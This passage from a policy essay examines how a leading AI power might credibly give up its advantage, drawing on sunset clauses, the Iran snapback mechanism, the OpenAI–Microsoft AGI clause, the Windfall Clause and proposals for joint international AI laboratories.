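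Even when an emergency power expires, the measures taken under it may continue. In 2018, the White House renewed a second national emergency over Iran about two months late. The Brennan Center notes that the emergency had technically lapsed, but the sanctions continued as before.

Governments can also extend an emergency power to problems that nobody had in mind when it was created. President Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that it has now been renewed for the 25th year in a row. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, says of the sanctions order that accompanied it, "No one decided the framework should be permanent." Each administration found it unthinkable to let the authority lapse, and officials later used it against targets in Venezuela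 and the fentanyl trade.

### When renewal takes a vote

Expiry dates have worked better when a legislature had to vote. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the 2001 attacks, gave investigators many new powers, 16 of which were to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It set new expiry dates for the other two and for a 2004 power to watch foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

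These three powers lapsed in June 2015. Congress revived them a day later, but in return it ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020, and a renewal bill failed after Trump threatened to veto it. So three of the 17 powers ended after more than 15 years, though agents could keep using them in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

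The 2015 bargain shows that a real deadline can force people who want to keep a power to accept limits on it. Congress also added 56 reforms in 2024 when it renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers spying on foreigners who use American communications services. In April 2026, House Republican leaders asked for another 18 months with no further changes. They cited rising threats from Iran, China and drug cartels in their notice, EIN Presswire's *The Leader’s Floor Lookout* (2026).

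A government can also prepare a substitute before the date arrives. Trump turned to the 150-day tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down those he had imposed under emergency powers. His Treasury secretary called the new tariffs a "five-month bridge" to other measures. By April, the White House was working on replacements under two other trade laws, according to Mayer Brown's *Congressional Affairs Quarterly Update* (2026). Importers might notice little difference when the legal basis changes.

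A state of emergency can end while many of its powers continue, as happened in France. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency, and parliament extended it six times. It ended on 1 November 2017, but a law passed two days earlier had put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still close places of worship, restrict suspects' movements, set up security zones and search homes, though a judge now had to approve the searches. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament postponed the date and then made them permanent in July 2021.

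These are all security powers, and politicians fear being blamed if an attack follows a lapse. Sunset clauses have had more effect where the stakes were lower. In Texas, most state agencies face abolition every 12 years or so unless the legislature votes to keep them. Since 1977, the state has abolished about 40 and merged about 50 into others. But a decisive lead in AI would be much more like a security power than a licensing board.

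EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports on a proposal by the legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver for short expiry periods, a vote by Congress, and closer review by courts. The proposal would probably end more emergencies than the present system. But if a rival needed the chance of renewal to be below one in eight, the record would give it little reassurance, even for powers that required a vote.

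### Who decides that the danger has passed?

Renewals would be easier to refuse if everyone could see that the danger was over, as the Romans usually could. With AI, the leader and its rivals would have to agree on a test of whether it had passed, and there are at least three candidates.

The most obvious test is a safety standard that AI systems would have to meet before the emergency could end. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms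 people at everything. The signed statement does not specify how far that share would have to fall to count as consensus. Also, one system passing today's tests is little evidence about next year's system, and most of the people qualified to judge might work for the leader.

Another possible test is whether rivals have accepted verified limits on their own AI development. This is easier to measure, because inspectors can count large data centres. But the leader would have a lot of influence over the result, because if it wanted to keep its advantage, it could offer terms that rivals were bound to refuse.

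The emergency could instead end once an international body is able to take over the job of containing dangerous AI. Outsiders could check whether the body had staff, money and access to data centres, but the leader could keep its advantage for longer by withholding all three.

Verified limits seem the best of these tests, because they depend on facts that both sides can observe. They would work better if the leader had to accept the same limits, since it would then have less to gain from making the terms unacceptable.

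Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development until it could proceed safely, which might take decades. The agreement would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

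Under this plan, the United States would give up its lead in AI at the start, which Scher and colleagues count among the plan's drawbacks. It would not have to promise to give up an overwhelming advantage later, so the Cincinnatus problem would mostly disappear. The countries would still have to decide when to lift the halt, because the agreement has no end date. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the coalition could change the limits on training. If the two countries disagreed about whether AI had become safe, the halt would presumably continue, so neither could end it just by declaring AI safe.

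The draft treaty's terms for leaving are much stricter than those of most treaties. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, a condition also found in arms control treaties. But during those 12 months it would have to help the other members make sure it couldn't build the banned systems, by giving up its large chip clusters or making them permanently unusable. The others could still act against it after it had left. However, if the United States or China refused to hand over its chips, the rest of the coalition might not be able to force it to.

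### There is always another rival

A leader that judged for itself when the danger had passed could almost always find a reason to wait. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They sensibly conclude that a halt has to be global. A dominant leader could use the same estimates to argue that it should keep its advantage until every possible competitor was under control.

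The list of competitors would also grow, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a dangerous system that only the leader can afford today would need one-hundredth as much computing power in a little over four years. Dozens of countries and companies might then be able to build it. The leader could honestly report each year that there were more potential threats than the year before.

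A clause could reduce this problem by naming the danger and the rivals it covers. The leader would then have to ask for new authority to deal with any new threat, instead of stretching the old authority. This would have prevented some of the stretching of the powers that followed the 2001 attacks. It would not stop a leader that could persuade everyone, perhaps correctly, that the new threat was worse.

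### The clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft tried tying a change of control to an event. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. OpenAI excluded AGI from the deal, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. This was meant to keep a commercial partner from getting the most powerful systems.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft stood to lose. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was vague enough to dispute. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. That is easier to measure, but it has little to do with whether a system is safe or how much power it gives its owner.

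In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also made the declaration matter less by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

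The clause reportedly ended in April 2026. The two companies replaced the event with calendar dates, even though they had excellent lawyers and courts to enforce their contract. Under the revised terms they announced that month, OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, and Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032.

Both companies had commercial reasons to change the deal, and investors dislike uncertainty, so this case doesn't prove that event triggers can't work. But the trigger became harder to accept as AGI seemed to get closer and more money depended on how it was defined. A leading AI power and its rival would have more at stake and no court with authority over them. They could sensibly borrow the idea of an independent panel, but they would have to agree on its members before either knew whom a ruling would favour.

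### The sanctions that came back

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a better trigger. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, the UN lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If a country in the deal reported that Iran was seriously failing to comply, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

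Under this mechanism, known as snapback, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep the relief, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that decision. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but their vetoes could not stop the earlier ones from returning.

The United States tried to use snapback, the Iran nuclear deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions, in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the UN Security Council's 15 members objected that it no longer had the right, and other countries ignored the attempt. Even an automatic trigger depends on other countries agreeing that the country using it has the right to do so.

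Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour and nine against. The sanctions returned on 28 September, but Iran, Russia and China called this legally void, and not everyone agreed to apply them.

The right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, which gave the Europeans a reason to start the 30-day process while they still had time to finish it. An aggressive AI leader might feel the same pressure as its own expiry date approached, and use its advantage while it still had one.

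A similar design for an AI lead would let any one rival end the leader's special privileges unless a large majority voted to keep them. The leader couldn't block this by itself. But snapback restored penalties on Iran, a country much weaker than those imposing them, and it did not remove any of Iran's uranium. The power shift problem would still apply to a leader with a decisive advantage.

### A sample clause

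Suppose a leader has 90 units of compute and its main rival has 10, roughly the present ratio between the United States and China. They agree on these terms:

1. The leader may keep its extra compute for four years, to contain dangerous AI systems.
2. After two and a half years, it hands 10 units to the rival, and another 10 every six months, so that each has 50 at the end of the fourth year.
3. A council of nine can postpone a handover by six months if seven members agree. The leader's side and the rival's side have three seats each, and neutral countries have three.
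4. If the leader misses a handover, the countries that supply its chipmaking machines and materials stop deliveries, unless seven members vote to continue them.

This avoids several of the weaknesses above. The leader can't renew its own authority, and even with every neutral vote it would still need one from the rival's side. A physical change takes place at each date, and the penalty takes effect by default. The rival learns 18 months before the end, rather than on the last day, whether the leader is keeping its word.

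The arrangement could still fail if the leader gained a decisive advantage in the second year. By the first handover, the leader might no longer need foreign machines and could ignore the council. Starting the handovers earlier would protect the rival better, but it would also give the rival more compute when the danger was greatest.

Equal compute might not mean equal power either. If the leader's methods got four times as much out of each chip, it would still be four times as strong after the last handover. The clause could require the leader to share its methods too, but inspectors can't count methods as they count chips, and the leader could hold back the best ones.

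The council could also make the wrong decision. Suppose a dangerous system escaped in the third year and the leader needed all its compute to stop it. The rival's three members might refuse to postpone the handover because their country wanted the chips, or because they suspected the leader was exaggerating. The leader would then have to break the agreement or risk everyone's safety. If it broke the agreement for a good reason, the rival couldn't tell whether the leader had ever meant to keep it.

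## Do pledges to share the benefits reassure those left behind?

Ending a lead is hard to arrange, so a leading power might instead keep it and promise other countries money, medicines or the use of its AI systems. Those countries would then have something to gain from its success, and perhaps less reason to stop it. How far they could rely on the promise depends on whether the leader could later take back what it had given.

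### What the leader can take back

Justen's essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats sharing benefits as one side of a trade. For example, the American government might give allies monitored access to its best models in return for help keeping weaponised AI from spreading. He cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent, since it helped western Europe recover after the Second World War and gave the United States stronger allies and new markets.

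Justen's list of things to share includes cash, power grids, military protection and a say in how the leader develops AI. If the leader turned hostile, the recipient would keep much more of some of these than of others.

| What the leader shares | Can it take this back? | What the recipient would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments | It can stop future ones | The money it has already received |
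| Use of AI models over the internet | Yes, at any time | Whatever it built with them |
| A promise of military protection | Yes, perhaps without the recipient knowing | Its own forces |
| A vote or veto on how the leader uses its AI | Yes, unless others can enforce it | A legal complaint |
| Medical or engineering knowledge | No | The knowledge |
| Chips delivered to the recipient's territory | Only by force or a hidden off switch | Compute, until the chips wear out |
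| Model weights | No | A system it can run itself, if it has the compute |

Justen separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing by asking whether a gift changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. This test usually gives the same answer as asking whether the leader can take the gift back. But the leader can't take back a cure for malaria, for example, and the cure wouldn't help a rival defend itself against an army. Conversely, a veto counts as power-sharing, but a dominant leader could ignore it. To feel safe, a rival needs something that the leader can't take back and that would help the rival resist.

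The leader can also adjust how much it gives. Justen suggests sharing models that are one to three generations old, do only one job, or run slowly under supervision. These limits make sharing safer for the leader, but they leave the recipient with less to fall back on. Gifts the leader can take back can even increase its power. A country that ran its hospitals and tax offices on American models would be richer, but Washington could threaten to switch the models off.

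### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed benefit-sharing proposal is for companies. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a contract under which an AI company would have to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. The amount would depend on the company's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They offer these rates as an illustration:

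| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like income tax bands. Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion.

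That would pay for a great deal of medicine and schooling, but it is less than a tenth of the company's profit, so the company would still have more than $4.5 trillion before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause distributes the profits from advanced AI but not control of it. If the company paid in shares, the shares would have no voting rights.

The proposal is designed to make the promise hard to escape. The company's profit would include its subsidiaries' profits and the proceeds of any sale of its AI to another company. The 1% band is partly meant to have the company start paying small amounts early. This tests the arrangements while little is at stake, and makes it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

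But a company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. These ideas might work against a very rich company, but they assume it would still obey a court.

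The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. That is a serious problem if the aim is to limit power as well as poverty, because the company would be best able to refuse the large payments when they fell due.

### An offer from the winner

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that democracies must reach superintelligence first. He proposes that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China and other rivals a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

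He expects rivals to accept because they would know they had lost, and he hopes the offer would discourage a desperate last attack. This could work if the only alternative were worse, since even an unreliable promise may be better than nothing. But rivals weak enough to accept for that reason would also be unable to enforce the deal. Before the offer was made, they would have no deal to protect, and if they expected the offer, they might prefer to act while they could still bargain for better terms.

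Aschenbrenner's offer combines restraint with shared benefits. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing advanced AI, because the United States could break the agreement and leave China with "little to show for its costly commitment". He thinks the United States might have to share power too. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, disputes that superintelligence must make the country that builds it an untouchable hegemon, and argues for giving rivals some power over the most capable systems.

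### Technology in return for restraint

A leader can't take back knowledge it has shared, but it can stop sharing more. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could trade knowledge for restraint with no one to enforce the bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building weapons.

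Their model has two states, one of which starts ahead. In each period, both decide whether to pay for AI research. Research can lead to a useful discovery but can also cause an accident that hurts both states. One discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, though nobody knows in advance which. The state that reaches it first gains in every later period, and the other loses.

Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the other state resumes research, the bargain ends and both go back to racing.

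Both states can gain if the leader shares its technology and the other stops racing. The state that is behind gets new technology without paying to develop it, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and there are fewer accidents. But sometimes the bargain holds only if the gap between them is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the state that is behind has a good enough chance of overtaking that it prefers to race. If the lead is three or more, the leader is so unlikely to lose that it stops sharing.

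This happens when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that a state will keep doing research however far behind it is. If they are worth less, a state far enough behind gives up anyway. If they are worth too much, the states race however large the gap is. Higher stakes can make a bargain possible. When Stafford and Trager make losing a quarter as bad, the bargain in their example fails at every gap. The state behind would accept it, but the leader no longer minds a race enough to share anything.

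Paying a rival not to race can fail where sharing technology works, because the leader's advantage grows while it pays. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was ten discoveries ahead, when its rival would be too far behind to race. The rival expects this, so it resumes racing when the gap reaches nine. The leader expects that in turn, so it stops paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so they never make the deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the rival close enough to resume racing. Justen similarly suggests that China halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement.

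The bargain can hold even if one side can't see whether the other is cheating. In one version of the model, the state that is behind can do research in secret, but it may choose not to if the breakthrough is far away or accidents would do serious harm.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that this gave them nothing, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Alliances and security guarantees also helped limit the spread, and the historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty was such a trade. However, some studies have found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely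 to seek weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for getting weaker states to forgo a capability than for getting the strongest to give up their advantage. It obliges the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament but sets no deadline, and more than half a century later they still have nuclear weapons.

Stafford and Trager's model ends when one state reaches transformative AI. The leader keeps that last discovery to itself, and its rival bears the loss from then on. The rival has agreed to lose in return for help before that point, which makes sense only if the breakthrough is a long way off. In the example above, the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average. A rival that expected the breakthrough next year would get very little help before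 losing.

The model also leaves out war and sabotage. A rival that could destroy the leader's data centres would have a third option besides racing and accepting the bargain. And if the bargain depends on a moderate gap, a leader that widened its lead to 12 to 24 months, as Anthropic hopes America will, might lose interest in sharing just as its rival became more afraid. Another risk, Justen warns, is that countries might speed up their AI programmes to be paid for slowing down.

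### Promising before anyone knows who will win

Countries can agree to share the benefits most easily before they know who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could promise in advance that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of it, because the gamble would probably leave them with nothing. But once one of them has won, it no longer faces that risk and so loses this reason to share.

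The same is true of companies. If a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the $5 trillion in the example above, signing the Windfall Clause costs it about $488 million on average. If its chance rises to one in two, the average cost is $244 billion. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter paper with the same title, therefore argues that the commitment should be in force before any company has a serious prospect of such profits.

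There is some reason to think that an early pledge could survive the news of who is ahead. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use a model in which companies can develop AI faster by spending less on safety. When they know one another's abilities, the winner's chance of avoiding a disaster is

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. Δ is the winner's head start over the next company. The other term, e, measures how much companies hate losing to one another, from 0 if they don't mind to 1 if it would be as bad as a disaster. The more they hate losing, the more safety they give up in order to win.

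Suppose Δ is 0.4 and e is 0.8, so the winner has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. Now suppose all the companies agree that the winner will donate half of the prize, and they consider those donations only 20% as bad as a disaster. Losing then matters less, because half of the prize will go to causes they mostly like. The effective value of e falls to 0.44, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 90%. If winning the whole prize safely is worth 1, the winner's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 and a loser's from 0.1 to 0.45, so even a company that knows it is ahead does better by keeping the agreement.

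Bova and colleagues find that companies in their model rarely want to withdraw from the clause when they learn who is ahead. They suggest encouraging companies to join by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs.

In the model, though, the companies learn who is ahead before the race is over, while a disaster could still ruin them all. Once the winner has built its AI safely, that danger has passed. In the example, the winner would then get 0.9 by honouring the pledge and 1 by keeping everything.

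The winner could ask to renegotiate the agreement rather than break it, and those who depended on its services or investments might feel they had to accept.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI made an early promise to share an AI windfall. In 2019, it set up a commercial company controlled by its nonprofit and limited how much investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment earned $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

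In October 2025, OpenAI replaced these limits with ordinary shares, whose value has no ceiling. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, allowed the change after negotiating conditions.

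The new arrangement may be better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is only moderately successful. Suppose investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. If the company's owners received $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the caps but would get $260 billion from a 26% stake. If they received $10 trillion, it would have got $9 trillion under the caps but would now get $2.6 trillion, plus whatever its right to extra shares brought in. So OpenAI weakened its promise most for an enormous windfall, which is what the caps were for.

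OpenAI has not replaced the caps with a similar promise. In his April 2026 principles, Altman lists "universal prosperity" as a goal but doesn't commit the company to any payment. He writes that governments may need to consider new economic models so everyone can share in the gains.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, asked a court to enforce its founding promises. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk accused Altman and his top deputy of secretly turning to moneymaking. Musk also sued Microsoft, claiming that its $10 billion investment in 2023 had led OpenAI to remove the profit cap.

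On 18 May, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he had missed a three-year time limit. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury found for Microsoft on the same ground. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

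Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal might be hard to win. Musk said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, any appeal will probably depend on a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable person should have understood that OpenAI had changed.

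A time limit on lawsuits causes particular trouble when a company moves away from a promise gradually. Someone who sues at the first sign of change may have no breach to point to, but waiting for a clear one may take them past the deadline. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that the judge had refused to end the case before trial on the ground that Musk sued too late, because his version of events put his claims within the three-year limit.

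OpenAI's second defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, was that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. Its lawyers also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. The Windfall Clause would avoid the problem of specificity by stating the sums in advance and making the recipients parties to the contract, so that they could sue.

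The case leaves open whether an American court would hold an AI company to a founding promise, but OpenAI at least had to defend itself before a judge whose orders were binding.

### Allies, citizens and rivals

Sharing has the best chance of reassuring people who expect the leader to neglect rather than attack them. Most American allies are more afraid of losing access to the best AI than of invasion. A few years of cheap medicine and useful software would make them better off even if the sharing later ended. The leader would also have a reason to keep sharing for as long as it wanted their bases or chipmaking machines.

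Citizens can benefit too, and they may be able to defend their share through elections. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend is very popular, and politicians who want to cut it risk their careers. But when oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Payments have continued every year since, though they now depend on the legislature. An AI dividend might last in the same way as long as the government still needed votes.

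A rival that fears for its survival is much harder to reassure. In Patell and Guest's game, with the numbers used earlier, the rival loses 20 if it attacks early and 100 if the leader dominates it, so it waits only if it thinks the chance of domination is 20% or less. Suppose a leader that keeps its word also gives the rival benefits worth 20. If p is the chance of domination, waiting is now worth 20(1 − p) − 100p, and the rival waits as long as p is no more than about 33%.

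So a generous offer can prevent a war when the rival is undecided. But the rival gets the 20 in benefits only if the leader keeps its word, and in that case the rival was safe anyway. If the leader breaks its word and dominates the rival, the benefits stop and the rival still loses 100. A rival that thought domination 40% likely would need benefits worth more than 33 to keep it from attacking. At 60%, it would need 100, as much as it stood to lose.

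Unlike gifts, power-sharing can reduce the chance of domination. If the rival had enough AI of its own to hit back, and this lowered the chance from 40% to 15%, the rival would wait even without gifts. However, the leader might have to hand over the dangerous systems it wanted to contain. It could avoid this by developing them jointly with others, in a laboratory that no single country controlled.

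## Could a joint international project hold the advantage instead?

If several countries developed the most powerful AI together, each would have a share of it from the start. The leading power would then have less to give up once the danger had passed, so its partners could rely less on its promise to do so. But it would have to give up part of its lead at the beginning.

A joint project could reassure its members but frighten the countries outside it, or the reverse. Members would still need to know that no single country among them could take the project over. Countries outside it would need to know that the members wouldn't use it to dominate them.

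### A laboratory shared by the United States and China

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, published by Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American AI laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek. They reject AI disarmament because a country that gave up advanced AI would also lose the medicines and economic growth it could bring. Giving up missiles, by contrast, frees money that a country can spend on schools.

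However, anyone who has a model can copy it almost for free, so a leader can let its rival catch up immediately by sharing its own. A promise to share would not be enough alone, since either country could keep its best model secret and send the other an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world. Each country could then be confident that nobody had a better model than the one it was using.

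The joint laboratory would offer researchers the highest pay, and both governments would put their AI investments into it. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version to suit each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models, roughly equally. A country with one ten-thousandth of the other's inference compute could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model.

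If the United States has nine times as much inference compute as China, in line with Parrack's estimate for total compute, an equal split would move 40% of their combined inference compute to China. The United States would therefore have to give up most of its lead when it joined, but nobody would have to trust a later American government to do so. According to Goldstein and Salib, the only sacrifice peace requires is "giving up a shot at ruling the world". Washington would probably add the loss of its bargaining power in trade and diplomacy.

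### A coalition modelled on a satellite network

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks for lessons in Intelsat, an international organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications network. The United States had the technology to build the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations.

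The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, so for those it had to win some European support. To get these terms quickly, the United States accepted that they would be temporary and committed to renegotiating them. The new agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40%. It also required COMSAT, the American company that managed the network, to hand over that role by 1979.

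The United States promised in advance to loosen its control of an important technology, communications satellites, and then did so. But it expected its technological lead to shrink anyway, and it cared most about the early decisions. The satellites also could not have given it a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought warns that if American dominance in AI grew over time, Washington might be less willing to make the same trade.

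A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. Forethought presents it as a best guess and expects many details to be wrong. Five of the nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could buy shares later. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its importance in chipmaking, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join.

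| | Joint US–China laboratory | Coalition project |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China | Nine founders, with others free to buy in |
| Votes | No voting rule | 52% for the United States and 15% for the other founders together; major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders |
| Location of compute | A roughly equal split of inference compute; no rule for training compute | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
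| Model weights | Each country gets its own version of a shared base model | Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights, and six must agree to unlock them |
| Exit | No rule | No rule, but members must agree permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first |

The other members of the coalition project could never outvote the United States. It could pass ordinary decisions alone, and their 48% would fall short of the two-thirds needed for major ones, which include releasing a model's weights and amending the treaty. If the other members thought the danger had passed and wanted to give outsiders the models, the United States could block the release. The deadline for permanent terms helps a little, but the treaty doesn't specify what happens if the talks fail. The temporary terms would probably continue, which would suit the United States.

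The other founders would have some power too, because the United States would need the support of at least five of them to deploy a model or change the principles that govern its behaviour. Those principles are supposed to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

The two-thirds rule could be weaker than it looks, because companies could buy shares but not vote. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% on offer to new members, and the project counted votes only from the remaining 77%. The American share of the vote would rise to about 68%, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. Unless the treaty ruled out this way of counting, the agreement of six founders would be the only real check.

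The missing exit rules also matter, because without them the strongest member could leave with the advantage. If the United States left the coalition, half the project's compute and perhaps most of its engineers would be on US territory, whereas New Zealand would take very little with it. A split between the United States and China would be more even, because each would already have the latest model and about half the inference compute. Either project could borrow a condition from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which a country that leaves must first give up or disable its large chip clusters.

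### Would the joint laboratory stay ahead?

Goldstein and Salib's plan fails if either country can secretly build a better model. They expect the joint laboratory to stay ahead because it would have the best researchers and the most compute. But a secret national laboratory could use the joint laboratory's discoveries without sharing its own.

Suppose the joint laboratory works 1.9 times as fast as a secret Chinese or American one, the same advantage that Parrack estimates for leading American companies over Chinese ones. In a year, the joint laboratory makes 19 advances and the secret one makes 10. If half of those 10 duplicate the joint laboratory's work, the secret laboratory ends the year with 24 advances to draw on (the joint laboratory's 19 and 5 of its own), while the joint laboratory has 19. The secret laboratory also might not need to train a model from scratch, because it could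 improve the shared model if its government had the weights.

The equal split of inference compute creates another opening, because once AI systems can do AI research, each country could use its share to run thousands of automated researchers, and its partner might not know what they were working on.

Intelsat also coexisted with national projects. The American armed forces built their own classified satellites, and export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. This didn't ruin Intelsat, because it was a commercial telephone and television network. Separate national projects would do much more harm to a joint AI laboratory, because its purpose is to ensure that neither country has anything better than the laboratory has.

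A laboratory on this scale would be hard to keep secret. Katzke and Futerman expect a rival to notice data centre construction, electricity use, chip movements and researchers' activities. The joint laboratory would make detection easier if it employed most of the best scientists and used most of the chips, since inspectors could look for missing scientists and chips. Forethought's treaty goes further by requiring permission for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations. Members would also have to show that the resulting model couldn't automate much AI research. Goldstein and Salib's plan seems to need similar rules.

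These checks would weaken with time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting large data centres would then no longer reveal who was building it.

Still, the joint laboratory could do some good without always having the best model. A country that was secretly five advances ahead would face a rival with the same base model and as many chips to run it on. Its advantage would be much smaller than if it alone had superintelligence, and might not be enough for domination. The plan is more convincing as a way to keep the gap small than as a guarantee that there is none.

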